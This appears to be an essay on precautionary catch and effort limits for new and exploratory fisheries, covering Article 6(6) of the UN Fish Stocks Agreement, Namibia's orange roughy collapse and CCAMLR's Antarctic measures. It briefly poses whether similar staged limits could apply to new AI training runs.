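# Cautious measures for new and exploratory fisheries, and their use as a model for limiting new AI training

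## Why new fisheries need early limits

Cautious measures for new and exploratory fisheries are rules for fishing a stock that nobody yet understands well. The fishery starts small, keeps its catch under a cap, collects data on the fish and their ecosystem, and expands only as its effects become better understood. CCAMLR, the commission of states that regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean, began developing such rules in 1989, according to Caddell's *Regulating New Fisheries*. Article 6(6) of the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement then made cautious measures a general duty of states.

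### Stocks, limits and assessments

A fish stock is a group of fish of one species that breed mostly with each other, so managers can treat them as a unit. A catch limit is the maximum weight of a species that vessels may take from an area in a season. An effort limit caps the number of vessels, hooks, pots or fishing days. To set either limit, managers need a stock assessment, which uses catch, survey or tagging data to estimate how many fish there are and how fishing changes that number. Assessments usually express the stock's size as biomass, the total weight of the fish, and compare it with the biomass before fishing began.

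One of the simplest assessment models is the Schaefer surplus production model, which Tutjavi (2018), in *Applicable statistical model to assess the status of the Namibian orange roughy*, writes as

B(t+1) = B(t) + r·B(t)·(1 − B(t)/K) − C(t)

Here B is the biomass in a given year, C is the catch, r is the rate at which the stock grows when it is small, and K is the size at which growth stops. The middle term is the surplus, the weight the stock adds in a year beyond what it needs to replace natural deaths. The surplus is zero when the stock is at K and largest when it is at half of K, where the surplus equals rK/4. A fleet that takes more than this every year will run the stock down. Managers of a new fishery therefore often plan to fish the stock down to around half its original size and hold it there. The plan depends on r and K, and nobody can observe either directly.

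A state can set limits for every vessel in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. On the high seas beyond, it controls only the vessels that fly its flag. A state that cuts its catch there may leave more fish for the others, so a limit works only if the fishing states agree on it. They do this through regional fisheries bodies, which set binding fishing rules for a sea area or a group of stocks. Usually a committee of scientists advises and the member states decide. For example, the Scientific Committee of SIOFA, a regional body in the southern Indian Ocean, reports to a Meeting of Parties on the state of the stocks and the yields they can sustain, according to SIOFA's *Orange roughy stock assessment (2024-2025)*.

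### Fishing runs ahead of the data

For an unfished stock, both r (the intrinsic growth rate) and K (the carrying capacity) are unknown. Research surveys are expensive, and a fisheries ministry cannot survey every species that might support a fishery, so the first data usually come from the fishing vessels. Those data take years to become informative. One season's catch cannot show a trend, and scientists learn how productive a stock is largely by watching it respond to fishing, which requires taking enough fish to cause a response. The fleet keeps fishing in the meantime. Caddell writes that new fisheries have too often begun with little or no information about the stock or its ecosystem, and have done significant damage before meaningful regulation could apply.

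The early data can also be misleading. Scientists often use catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per tow, as an index of abundance. If fish were spread evenly, half as many fish would mean half the catch per tow. But orange roughy, a deep-water species, gather in dense schools over seamounts and canyons, and skippers tow where the schools are. Catches of more than 20 tonnes within minutes are common. The catch per tow may therefore stay high while the stock shrinks. Tutjavi reports that New Zealand's scientists stopped using the index in their orange roughy assessments for this reason.

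These problems are worse for long-lived species. An unfished stock consists largely of old fish that have accumulated over many decades. The first fleets catch these fish, which makes the fishery look rich, but afterwards only the small yearly supply of young adults is left. Tingley (2018), in *Global review of orange roughy*, links the "boom and bust" history of orange roughy fisheries to poor early understanding of how productive the species is. Australian catches, for example, began in 1986, peaked at 42,000 tonnes in 1990 and fell to 5,000 tonnes by 1995. In the south-western Indian Ocean, fishing for orange roughy began in 1999, but SIOFA dates the first assessments there to 2018.

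### Orange roughy off Namibia

Namibia's orange roughy fishery went through the whole cycle in six years, although the government had set out to prevent this. All four of the fishery's main grounds lie inside Namibia's exclusive economic zone, so the government made the rules without needing any other state's consent.

The ministry began in 1994 by giving one company an experimental licence. In return for the risk, it promised the company half of any future catch limit. *The Namibian orange roughy fishery*, by ministry officials Oelofsen and Staby, reports that the ministry kept this promise. The company found its first large school in January 1995, and by mid-1996 four spawning grounds were known: Hotspot, Rix, Frankies and Johnies. Landings rose from 29 tonnes in 1994 to 6,743 in 1995 and 11,892 in 1996, all before the first stock assessment.

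A working group of officials, scientists and company managers made that assessment in January 1997, using only commercial catch records. They calculated how many fish the nets had caught per area of seabed swept, multiplied this by the area of each ground, and corrected for biases using factors the group negotiated. This gave a stock of about 306,000 tonnes. From that figure, they estimated with their models that the risk of the stock falling below half its unfished size was under 10%, even if the fleet caught 20,000 tonnes a year for seven years and then gradually reduced its catch to 6,000. The group recommended a limit of 15,000 tonnes, but the government was more careful and set it at 12,000.

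In July 1997 a research vessel surveyed the three main grounds with echo sounders, and the corrected estimate was about 118,000 tonnes, which was incompatible with the commercial figure. At its meeting in January 1998 the working group calculated the chance of ending a 14-year plan below half the unfished stock size. It was 24% if the commercial figure was right, even with the highest catches the group considered, and 98% if the acoustic figure was right. Members distrusted the acoustic survey because it was the first. They also rejected a newer estimate from the catch records, 224,000 tonnes, after the companies objected that some of the fishing effort had gone to other species. The group then looked at a three-year period, over which even the acoustic figure implied a risk of only 12%. Managers could always cut catches later, and the limit stayed at 12,000 tonnes.

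Six months later a second acoustic survey of the same grounds gave about 26,000 tonnes.

| Year | Estimate of unfished stock in use (tonnes) | Catch limit for the season (tonnes) | Landings (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 306,000 | 12,000 | 15,517 |
| 1998 | 306,000 | 12,000 | 11,792 |
| 1999 | none agreed | 9,000 | 2,498 |
| 2000 | 74,000 | 1,740 | about 1,600 |

The landings for 1997 exceed the limit partly because the season ran from May to April and fish from outside the marked grounds did not count against the limit. Sources differ on the totals, and Tutjavi puts the 1997 peak at 18,000 tonnes. For 1999 the group held a further 3,000 tonnes in reserve, to release if catch rates and surveys justified it, which they did not. In 2000 the government set a limit of 1,200 tonnes, then added 540 under pressure from the industry after a few good catches, although neither the surveys nor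 the average catch rates clearly showed an improvement.

The 74,000-tonne estimate came from a reanalysis of the old catch records. The original method had applied the very high catch rates inside dense schools to large areas where hardly anyone had fished. The first estimate was about four times too high overall, and eight times too high at Johnies. Scientists expected a species like this to yield 1 to 2% of its unfished biomass a year over the long term, which is roughly 3,000 to 6,000 tonnes on the first estimate and 740 to 1,480 on the revised one. The limit of 12,000 tonnes was above both ranges because the plan was to fish the stock down first. With the smaller stock, the 14 years the plan allowed for this shrank to two or three.

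Whether fishing alone emptied the grounds is still debatable. The acoustic estimate dropped by some 92,000 tonnes in a year, several times what the fleet landed. Oelofsen and Staby suspected that trawling had scattered the schools, or that the fish gather to spawn only in some years. To test this, the government closed Frankies in 1999, and in 2002 the acoustic index there was back near its 1997 level. Oelofsen and Staby concluded that this almost definitely ruled out overfishing as the only cause. Later surveys in Tutjavi show the Frankies index falling again, from about 25,800 tonnes in 2002 to 2,264 in 2007. This seems to weaken their case, but fishing can hardly explain the second fall either, because recorded landings from that ground never exceeded 158 tonnes a year between 2003 and 2007. The index evidently reflected how many fish had gathered on the ground as well as how many existed,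 which would have made it a poor guide for managers.

The ministry and the companies agreed to stop fishing in 2008. When surveys resumed in 2016, Tutjavi's model put the biomass at 17% of its original level at Johnies, 13% at Frankies and 11% at Rix. The model is simple and fits some of the early data badly, but it suggests that catches were far too high. It gives Johnies a maximum sustainable yield of 661 tonnes a year, and the fleet took about 11 times that in 1997 (7,539 tonnes). Even with no fishing, the model projects that Frankies will be at about a quarter of its original biomass in 2030 and that Rix will not recover. The journalist Niël Terblanché listed the six species with a Namibian catch limit for 2023, and orange roughy was not among them.

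The pace is slow because of the fish's biology. Orange roughy may live for more than a century, and off Namibia they first breed at about age 23. A fish that hatched in the year the fishery closed will start to breed around 2031.

Other countries are also still waiting for orange roughy to recover. Fisheries New Zealand's *Stock assessment of Chatham Rise orange roughy in 2025* (2025) puts the stock on the east and south of the Chatham Rise, which trawlers have fished for more than forty years, at 8 to 18% of its initial size. The New Zealand Government's *Seasonal closure to support orange roughy* (2026) announced in June 2026 that 4,983 square kilometres of spawning ground there would close for part of each year, following a large cut in the catch limit the year before. In the north-east Atlantic the catch limit is zero, and according to OSPAR's *Status Assessment 2025* (2025) nobody is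 monitoring the recovery. A closure protects the fish, but it also ends the supply of data from fishing vessels, so knowledge of the stock doesn't improve unless someone pays for surveys.

### The precautionary approach

Under the precautionary approach in fisheries law, states must be more cautious when information is poor, and they may not use missing information as a reason to delay protective measures. Without such a rule, a fleet can keep fishing until somebody proves harm, as happened off Namibia, where most of the fish were gone by then.

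Early limits on a new fishery are milder than a ban. *The precautionary approach to fisheries and its implications for fishery research*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, sorts decisions by how uncertain the outcome is and how serious a mistake would be. Where mistakes are minor and reversible, managers may proceed by trial and error. The precautionary approach is for cases in which the uncertainty and the possible consequences are both significant but at least partial recovery is highly likely, and the review places the development of new fisheries here. It reserves the stricter "precautionary principle", which in extreme readings has led to moratoria, for situations close to ignorance in which even partial recovery is highly unlikely. Where the risk is high and information is lacking, the review says the industry could have to supply the scientific proof, for instance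 through a pilot project. It also notes that people have often called for precaution in fisheries, but governments have rarely acted on it because the costs come early.

Namibia took some precautions. It licensed no more than five vessels, put two observers on each, and set its first catch limit below the one its advisers proposed. But the limit still depended on an estimate of the stock, and lowering the limit by a fifth helps little when the estimate is four times too high. A small fixed limit, held until two or more annual surveys were available, would not have depended on that estimate. By waiting, the companies would have lost some early income but very little fish, since most orange roughy left in the sea for two years are still there to catch.

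The working group had an argument for fishing harder, which was that light fishing may not change the catch rate enough to reveal how productive a stock is. A very low limit can therefore keep a fishery safe but leave the stock's productivity unknown for years. Surveys and studies of age and growth fill part of that gap, but someone has to carry them out. Namibia hoped that companies would explore if it offered them preferential rights to any new grounds they found. Oelofsen and Staby report that the companies with quotas preferred to fill them on the known grounds in the spawning season, when fishing was cheapest, and that the two without quotas never explored at all. Caddell points out that exploratory fisheries in general also have no settled standard for how much data should be enough to allow expansion.

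### The question about AI

Developers of artificial intelligence create a model, or develop it further, through a computation called a training run. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training method is the kind of model and learning process, regardless of the amount of compute used. A developer can therefore move beyond past experience with a new method, a much larger run, or both.

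Some of the evidence about the risks of a new AI training method or scale becomes available only after somebody has tried it, just as some of the evidence about an unfished stock becomes available only after fishing begins. The question is whether regulators could treat AI training as fisheries law treats a new fishery, and let it grow only as fast as knowledge of its risks.

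## Article 6(6) of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement

A United Nations conference adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995) in New York on 4 August 1995, and it came into force in December 2001. The agreement adds detail to the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to cooperate over fish that cross the outer edge of an exclusive economic zone. Article 6 sets out the precautionary approach, and its sixth paragraph covers new and exploratory fisheries in three sentences.

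### The three sentences

Under the first sentence, states must adopt "cautious conservation and management measures" as soon as possible. These include catch limits and effort limits "inter alia" (among other things), so a state may also add closed areas, gear rules or observers. It would be harder to argue that a state may omit either named limit, since each makes up for a weakness in the other. If a state sets only a catch limit, any number of vessels can race for the fish, and their owners will later press for a higher limit. The catch can climb under an effort limit alone as skippers learn where the schools are.

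Under the second sentence, the measures stay in force until there are "sufficient data to allow assessment" of how the fishery affects the long-term sustainability of the stock. States must then bring in measures based on that assessment. This data requirement is the exit condition, meaning the condition for lifting or replacing a temporary limit. It has no deadline, so the limits stay if the data never arrive. It can be met even if the assessment shows that the fleet should catch less than the cautious limit allowed.

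Read literally, the second sentence of Article 6(6) leaves a small gap. The cautious measures last until there are enough data for an assessment, but scientists may need another year to complete it, and states may need longer to agree on new limits. The word "whereupon" suggests that the new measures should take effect as soon as the cautious ones end. A state that took the rest of Article 6 seriously would keep the old limits until the new ones applied.

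Under the third sentence, the later measures must allow for the "gradual development" of the fishery, but only "if appropriate". The assessment therefore has to justify any expansion. Annex II of the Agreement also limits expansion through reference points. *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement* (Swan, 2024), a guide written for the UN, describes two kinds. A target reference point describes the state of the stock or fishery that managers want, and when a developing fishery reaches it, they should hold the fishery there. A limit reference point marks the edge of safe biological limits. If the fishery comes close to it, managers should severely curtail or stop further development.

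None of the three sentences in Article 6(6) requires anyone to collect the data needed to end the cautious measures. Article 5 requires states to collect and share data on vessel positions, catches and fishing effort, and to promote research. The second sentence of Article 6(6) also mentions only the fished stocks, whereas Article 5(d) also covers other species in the same ecosystem, and Article 6(3)(d) requires research programmes on them. The legal scholar Richard Caddell combines these duties in *Precautionary management and the development of future fishing opportunities* (2018), which describes Article 6(6) as requiring cautious measures in order to acquire catch data, so that states can assess the effects on both the stock and its ecosystem. This reading fits the purpose of the Agreement, but a state that read only Article 6(6) could miss the duties to collect data and to study effects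 on the ecosystem.

### Which stocks and states

The Agreement applies to straddling stocks, which live both inside an exclusive economic zone and on the high seas next to it, and to highly migratory stocks such as tuna. Most of its rules apply only on the high seas, but Articles 6 and 7 also apply to these stocks inside national waters, so a coastal state must take cautious measures for a new fishery there. Under Article 3(3), states must also consider developing countries' ability to take such measures.

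The Agreement does not cover sedentary species or discrete high seas stocks. Sedentary species are those that, at the stage when people harvest them, either stay still on or under the seabed or move only in contact with it. Discrete high seas stocks live entirely beyond national waters. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has described the exclusion of these stocks as one of the most prominent gaps in global fisheries law. Rafaly (2022), in *The Concept of "Marine Living Resources"*, points out that they are mainly deep-water species and reports that other scholars think the Agreement's general principles could extend to them.

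This gap is a particular problem for new fisheries, because whether a stock straddles a boundary depends on where the fish live and breed, and nobody may know that when fishing begins. Molenaar's *The South Tasman Rise Arrangement of 2000 and other Initiatives on Management* examined three orange roughy fisheries and found discrete stocks, straddling stocks and stocks that states could not agree how to classify. The duty to be cautious can therefore depend on information that only fishing or a survey would provide.

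The Agreement binds only states that have joined it, because under a general principle of treaty law, a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. FAO identifies this principle as a limit on the whole system. A company can take advantage of this by registering its vessel in a country that has not joined. Nine states joined between the review conferences of 2016 and 2023, according to the 2023 conference report circulated by Jareš (2023).

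### From the treaty to the vessel

Article 6(6) is addressed to states, so a skipper has no duties under it until a government creates them. On the high seas this usually takes two steps. First, the states that fish for the stock agree on measures through a regional fisheries body. Under Article 10, they must use this body to adopt conservation measures, share out catch or effort where appropriate, agree on data standards, and obtain scientific advice. Second, each flag state (the country where a vessel is registered) makes those measures binding on its vessels through laws and licences.

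Article 8(4) gives states a reason to take part, because only states that belong to the regional body or agree to apply its measures may have access to the fish those measures cover. Where no body exists, Article 8(5) requires the coastal and fishing states to set one up or make some other arrangement. Setting up a body or arrangement can take years, and a new fishery may well begin in a place that no regional body covers. At the 2023 conference, some delegations were still concerned about areas and stocks without a regional body.

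Imposing a limit takes fewer steps in a state's own zone, because the government can write it directly into the licence. On the high seas, each government has more opportunities to delay. The Agreement addresses this only in general terms, by requiring states to agree on procedures that allow timely decisions.

### What counts as new, cautious and sufficient

The Agreement does not define a new or exploratory fishery. Caddell (2016), in *The International Regulation of New and Exploratory Fisheries*, noted that some regional bodies use the two words interchangeably. CCAMLR, whose earlier Antarctic rules strongly influenced the idea, does distinguish them. Rafaly adopts the working definition in Caddell's 2018 article, under which a fishery is new or exploratory if vessels target a species that nobody has fished commercially, try out a new area under existing rules, or use a new method in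 an existing fishery. A fleet that doubles its catch of a familiar species on familiar grounds with familiar gear meets none of these tests. Only the general rules of Articles 5 and 6 apply to it, even if the larger catch puts the stock in a condition that nobody has observed before.

"Cautious" is equally open to interpretation. A United Nations draft of 19 July 1995 used "conservative", and the delegates changed it in the last two weeks of negotiation. They may have done so for style, because "conservative conservation measures" reads badly, but the new word also matches "more cautious" in Article 6(2), the treaty's core statement of the precautionary approach.

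The Agreement did not apply to the Namibian orange roughy fishery at the time. If it had, the government's failure to set a catch limit for the first three years would have been a clear breach. By January 1997, however, the working group had an assessment, and the government could have claimed that the exit condition was met. Article 6(6) sets no standard for how good an assessment must be, and this one was badly wrong.

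Article 6(2) would have mattered a year later, when the first acoustic survey contradicted that assessment. The information was then uncertain, and leaving the limit at 12,000 tonnes would have been hard to defend. But the rule doesn't specify how much more cautious managers should be. A government could have cut the limit to 11,000 tonnes and said it was being more cautious, though the fish would have run out almost as fast.

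The rest of the Agreement only partly defines sufficient data. Article 5(b) requires measures to be based on the best scientific evidence available, which may be very poor in a new fishery. Annex I requires states to supply series of catch and effort figures, discards, the place and time of fishing and, where appropriate, the length, weight and sex of the fish. The data must be detailed enough for an effective stock assessment. Because that standard is close to the test in Article 6(6), the Annex does not settle how many years of records, or how precise an estimate, would be enough. In practice, the scientists who advise the regional body make that judgement first, and then the member states do, some of which want to fish more.

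Under Annex II, states must set provisional reference points for poorly known stocks, and may base them on similar stocks that scientists understand better. This would have helped with part of Namibia's problem, since scientists already had a rough idea of how small a share of its biomass such a species can yield. But the estimate that proved so wrong was the size of the stock, which can't be inferred from stocks elsewhere.

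FAO's 2009 guidelines for deep-sea fisheries are voluntary, but they are more specific than the treaty about what "cautious" could mean. As Swan summarises them, states should set precautionary effort limits where they have no reliable assessment, and spatial catch limits where appropriate, so that a fleet cannot empty one ground after another. States should also monitor all fishing effort, review stock indices regularly, and lower the limits when they detect a significant decline.

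### Whether fishing may start first

Article 6(6) does not expressly require approval before the first vessel sails, but the phrase "as soon as possible" could be read to require catch limits before fishing starts. Setting a small catch limit requires no data, and Article 6(2) rules out waiting for data, so a government that knows of a planned fishery can set a limit before it opens. This argument is strong for a coastal state that issues the licences, but weaker on the high seas, where other states may learn of a fishery only from its landings and regional bodies often meet only once a year.

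Article 8(2) partly provides for early notice. When someone is developing a new fishery for a straddling or highly migratory stock, states must consult in good faith and without delay, and any interested state can ask for talks. Until they agree, states must observe the Agreement and have due regard for each other's rights. But no state has a veto, and the fleet may keep fishing during the talks.

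Rafaly goes further and reads Article 6(6) as concerned with impact assessments "prior to any exploration or exploitation". The wording doesn't support this well, because the assessment in its second sentence uses data that accumulate while the cautious measures are in force. The 2009 guidelines are better evidence for her view, because they provide for assessments of planned fishing. She concedes, however, that such assessments are not typical of fisheries law and that no single regime governs them on the high seas.

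Rafaly also draws on the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999, in which Australia and New Zealand challenged a Japanese programme of experimental fishing. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered all three countries to refrain from such programmes unless the others agreed or the catch counted against the country's annual allocation. Rafaly concludes that states which fish experimentally must act with "prudence and caution" and cooperate, for example by sharing data and giving notice. The cases support a strict reading of Article 6(6) only indirectly, because the tuna fishery was an old one and the Tribunal was applying the 1982 Convention. The order does suggest that a state cannot avoid a catch limit by calling its fishing research.

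Some other rules are stricter than Article 6(6). The EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 601/2004* (2004) prohibits new fisheries in CCAMLR's waters without prior authorisation. For bottom fishing, Swan cites UN General Assembly resolution 78/68, under which states should close areas with vulnerable marine ecosystems, such as seamounts and cold-water corals, until they have measures to prevent significant harm to those ecosystems. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, but this one, unlike Article 6(6), puts protection before fishing.

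### The FAO Code of Conduct

FAO's member states adopted the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries in October 1995, less than three months after the Agreement. Paragraph 7.5.4 of the Code repeats Article 6(6) almost word for word, with "should" in place of "shall". The Code is voluntary, so the paragraph is not legally binding.

The Code is much broader, though, as it covers fisheries of every kind. Paragraph 7.5.4 applies to discrete high seas stocks, sedentary species and stocks that live wholly inside one country's zone. This breadth would have mattered for Namibia's orange roughy, because the main grounds lay inside Namibia's zone and the Agreement would have applied only if the stock also extended beyond it. But the Code uses the same words as the Agreement, so it has the same gaps. A government that follows it in good faith still has to decide for itself how small a cautious limit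 is and when the data are good enough.

In its separate guidelines on the precautionary approach, FAO recommends that every fishery have, at a minimum, rules on who may fish (for instance, a licence for each boat), requirements to report data, and a process for planning fuller management. A government that has these in place before a new fishery opens can at least count the vessels and their catch from the first season.

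### Later commentary and UN practice

More than twenty years after the Agreement, Caddell found "minimal analysis" of what the law requires between the start of fishing and full commercial management. His article collects the international law and practice on this interim stage, focusing mainly on the Antarctic and vulnerable deep-sea habitats. Elsewhere, he attributes the neglect partly to the assumption behind much of fisheries management that stocks stay where they are or move predictably. He expects this assumption to fail more often as fish shift towards cooler or deeper water and fleets follow them.

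Caddell argues that some risk is inevitable in a new fishery and that a full picture of the stock will probably never be available, so he doesn't think a better definition of sufficient data would remove the difficulty. He concludes that fisheries moving out of the exploratory stage will face stronger controls. This seems sensible when nobody can define the exit condition exactly, because a mistake about the data does less damage if the catch rises slowly afterwards. The treaty's phrase "gradual development" allows for such controls.

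Caddell (2015) also listed a wider set of concerns than Article 6(6) covers, including weak oversight and compliance, and competition with existing fisheries, especially subsistence and indigenous ones. A new fishery could comply fully with Article 6(6) and still take fish or fishing grounds away from people who depended on them. States would have to address this under other provisions, such as the duty in Article 5(i) to take account of artisanal and subsistence fishers.

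Rafaly calls the global regulation of new and exploratory fishing "ambiguous and lacking in clarity". She suggests that if states do nothing, the fishing could count as unregulated under FAO's 2001 plan against illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. Fishing is unregulated in this sense if the stock or area has no conservation measures and the fishing is inconsistent with a state's duties to conserve marine life. She considers the term's legal scope unclear too, and the plan is voluntary.

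The UN's own guidance on Article 6(6) adds little. In it, Swan paraphrases the provision and gives it one item in a checklist for governments: whether they have adopted cautious measures, including catch and effort limits, as soon as possible. The checklist does not cover when such measures should end or who decides that the data are sufficient. Her examples of how states apply Article 6 are mostly about reference points and rules for setting catches. Swan expressly avoids interpreting the treaty, so her guide could hardly have settled these points.

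At the 2023 Review Conference, governments discussed the same problem as part of a general discussion of precaution. According to the report Jareš circulated, several delegations said that a lack of data made science-based measures difficult and increased the need for caution. One delegation inferred from the condition of the stocks that existing measures were not cautious enough where data were lacking. Another thought that all the necessary instruments were in place and the remaining problems were implementation and capacity.

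Both may be right, since the duty exists and what it lacks is mostly detail that a regional body can supply. Several bodies have included the duty in their founding treaties, and some have written more detailed rules. SIOFA's *CMM 17(2025) New and exploratory fisheries* (2025), for example, is based on the principle that such fisheries should not expand faster than the necessary information comes in.

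## The Antarctic rules for new and exploratory fisheries

CCAMLR's rules for the Southern Ocean rest on the same principle as SIOFA's and are much older. They consist mainly of two conservation measures, which bind CCAMLR's members. *Conservation Measure 21-01 (2019)* covers new fisheries, and *Mesure de conservation 21-02 (2025)* covers the exploratory fisheries they become.

### How the rules began

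The Commission admits in the preambles to both measures that Antarctic fisheries had started before anyone had enough information to advise on managing them. In 21-01 it adds that it cannot do its job without advance notice of a new fishery. In 1991, two years after the Commission began work on rules for new fisheries, its secretariat submitted a paper called "New and developing fisheries" to the annual meeting, according to CCAMLR's list of documents. CCAMLR's schedule of measures for the 1991/92 season includes "Notification that Members are Considering Initiating a New Fishery", which is also the title of today's 21-01.

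In an early case in 1992, Chile and the United States gave notice that they wanted to fish for toothfish, a large predatory fish, near the South Sandwich Islands. According to STECF, a committee that advises the European Union on fisheries, the Commission set a precautionary limit of 240 tonnes, and the fishery opened as a new fishery in the 1992/93 season. Namibia's first limit for orange roughy, five years later, was fifty times as high, although the two stocks may have differed in size.

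A duty to give notice controls only the start of a fishery, so in 1993 the Commission added a measure for the years that follow. It became measure 21-02 in 2002. CCAMLR's *Exploratory Fisheries* (2010) lists fifteen versions of it, the latest from October 2025.

Both measures serve Article II of the 1980 Convention that created the Commission. The Convention's objective is conservation, which Article II defines to include "rational use", so members may fish if they follow three principles. They must not reduce a harvested population below the level that ensures a stable supply of young, and they should keep it close to or above the size at which it grows by the greatest amount each year. In the Schaefer model, that size is half of K. They must also maintain the ecological relationships between the harvested species and "dependent and related" ones, such as the seabirds that eat it. Finally,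 they must prevent, or minimise the risk of, ecosystem changes that may not be reversible within two or three decades.

Namibia's plan for orange roughy set a similar target for the stock, but a CCAMLR fishery could meet it and still breach Article II by leaving too little food for predators. *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) describes CCAMLR's precautionary approach as setting low or even zero catch limits while scientists gather more information.

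### Proposing a new fishery

Suppose a company wants to catch squid in one of CCAMLR's numbered subareas of the Southern Ocean. It plans to use jigs, which are lines of barbed lures, where other vessels already catch toothfish on longlines. The company cannot apply to CCAMLR directly, so it has to persuade its government, a CCAMLR member, to propose the fishery.

CCAMLR classifies a fishery by its species, method and area together. Under 21-01, a fishery is new if any one of three conditions holds:

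- Members have not submitted information from surveys or exploratory fishing on the stock's distribution, abundance, demography, potential yield and identity.
- Members have never submitted catch and effort data.
- Members have not submitted catch and effort data for the two most recent seasons in which vessels fished.

The squid fishery is therefore new, no matter how much CCAMLR knows about toothfish. It would still be new if trawlers had already caught squid in the same subarea, because jigging is a different method. The rules also depend on the area. CCAMLR's *Fishery notifications* lists six areas with established fisheries for krill, the small crustaceans that many Antarctic animals eat. A member that wants to fish for krill anywhere else must apply under the exploratory rules.

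As in Caddell's working definition, the size of the catch doesn't affect whether a fishery counts as new. If the squid fleet later tried to catch ten times as much, only the catch limit would prevent it. A fishery becomes new again if vessels keep fishing but nobody reports the data for two seasons. Bottom trawling on the high seas always counts as a new fishery and needs the Commission's approval for specific areas.

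The government must notify the Commission by 1 June before the season in which it wants to fish. As late as 2018, CCAMLR's website listed 20 July as the date for new fisheries, so the scientists now have about seven more weeks to study a proposal. The government names the vessels, pays a fee, and promises in advance to carry out any data collection plan that the Scientific Committee draws up.

The notification comes with a fishery operations plan. For the squid fishery, the plan would give the species, the method, the region and the highest catch the government proposes for the season. It would also describe what surveys have found, which predators depend on squid, and the likely yield, judging by similar fisheries elsewhere. The government only has to supply as much of this as it can. A strict requirement would be self-defeating, because the lack of this information is usually what makes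 a fishery new. A government can therefore submit a very thin plan without breaking the rule, and the scientists have to decide how much the gaps matter.

The Scientific Committee reviews the proposal and writes the data collection plan. The plan sets out the data that vessels must record and, where appropriate, where they must fish. The Commission then considers the committee's advice at its annual meeting in late October and may take "such action as it deems necessary". It decides by consensus, so a measure passes only if none of its 27 members objects.

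The government may not start the fishery until this process is over. Measure 21-01 therefore settles whether fishing may begin before anyone has reviewed it, which Article 6(6) of the Fish Stocks Agreement leaves open. Caddell describes the system as requiring the members' prior approval for a new fishery. The text is slightly weaker, because except for bottom trawling it requires the government to wait for the process to end but does not expressly require the Commission's approval. A government that heard nothing from the Commission could try to start the fishery without approval, though this would be hard to reconcile with the measure's purpose.

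Measure 21-01 also does not require a scientific observer, the independent person on board who records the catch and samples the fish. The omission is odd, because scientists know least about a new fishery in its first season. The European Union proposed adding this requirement in October 2025, but members did not reach consensus, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025). The Commission can still require an observer in the measure it adopts for a particular fishery.

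### The yearly cycle

The squid fishery starts as a new fishery and later becomes exploratory. The measures don't specify when, but the most likely reading is that this happens once the first catches have produced some data. From then on, 21-02 applies and the government must notify again by 1 June each year. The company has no standing right to fish until the fishery leaves exploratory status.

The operations plan now has to describe the gear in detail, including any features that affect which animals it catches. Vessels may use only the gear in the plan unless the Scientific Committee has approved a change for research. This restriction matters for the data as well as for compliance, because changing the gear can change the catch per day even when the number of squid stays the same.

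Three scientific working groups review the plan: one on statistics and modelling, one on the ecosystem, and one on fish stocks. The Scientific Committee then advises the Commission on the science, and a separate committee advises it on compliance. Every vessel must carry a scientific observer designated under CCAMLR's rules. After the season, the government submits the data by the date set in the data collection plan, and the process starts again.

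| Requirement | New fishery (21-01) | Exploratory fishery (21-02) |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | By 1 June | By 1 June, every year |
| Data collection plan | Yes | Yes |
| Catch limit | At the Commission's discretion | Not substantially above what the data require |
| Scientific observer | Not required by the measure | On every vessel |
| Ban for missing data | None | Until the data arrive and scientists can review them |

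CCAMLR has recently enforced the notification deadline strictly. On 1 June 2025 Ecuador submitted a notification to join an exploratory toothfish fishery, but the notification named the wrong vessel and lacked a form on vulnerable seabed ecosystems. The missing documents arrived on 3 June. Ecuador argued that it had met the deadline and merely updated its information. The Commission disagreed, and the vessel lost its chance to fish in 2025/26.

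The two days may not have been the only reason, since an association of toothfish companies had told the meeting that the vessel had links to a known illegal fisher. Ecuador said its own checks on the company had found no such links. Under paragraph 8 of 21-02, the secretariat should leave incomplete notifications out of its annual report to the Commission. It included Ecuador's anyway, and members could not agree whether to change this practice.

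A complete notification doesn't guarantee access either. At the same meeting, some members said they could not support Russia's notifications for two toothfish vessels because they doubted that Russia adequately controlled the vessels. The Commission had already found that the notifications met the formal requirements.

The 2025 version of 21-02 made one small addition, requiring operations plans to describe the vessel's conversion factors, which are used to calculate the weight of whole fish from that of processed fish. If a vessel uses a factor of 1.7, for example, 100 tonnes of headed and gutted fish count as a catch of 170 tonnes. If the true factor is 1.8, the vessel has actually caught 180 tonnes, and the error affects both the catch limit and the stock assessment.

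The 2019 version made two other changes to CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 21-02 (2017)*. It allowed scientists to review an endorsed multi-year plan every two years instead of every year, and it provided for a full refund of the fee if a Commission decision stops the fishing. The catch-limit rule, the exit conditions and the ban for missing data have not changed since at least 2017.

### A catch limit based on the need for data

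Paragraph 4 of CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 21-02 (2019)* requires the Commission to set a precautionary catch limit every year. The limit must be "not substantially above that necessary to obtain the information" in the data collection plan. That information must also be what scientists need to judge whether the fishery can leave exploratory status.

Under these rules, managers first decide what they need to find out, and then work out how much fish the vessels will have to catch to do it. In most fisheries, managers start with an estimate of the stock and use it to work out how much the fleet can take.

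A simplified calculation for the squid fishery shows how this could work. Suppose the scientists want to know the average catch per haul, and individual hauls vary with a standard deviation of s times the average. If the hauls are independent, the number needed for a standard error of e times the average is

n = (s/e)²

If each haul brings in h tonnes on average, collecting the data will require a catch of about hn tonnes. With s = 1 and h = 0.5, the vessels need 25 hauls and 12.5 tonnes of squid for an error of 20%. An error of 10% takes 100 hauls and 50 tonnes, and an error of 5% takes 400 hauls and 200 tonnes. If the target error in the plan is 10%, a limit of 55 tonnes would clearly comply with paragraph 4, while a limit of 500 tonnes would clearly breach it.

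This calculation doesn't use the size of the stock, which is a great advantage when nobody knows it. Under paragraph 4, Namibia's overestimate of its orange roughy would have done much less damage, because a higher estimate of the stock doesn't increase the number of samples that scientists need.

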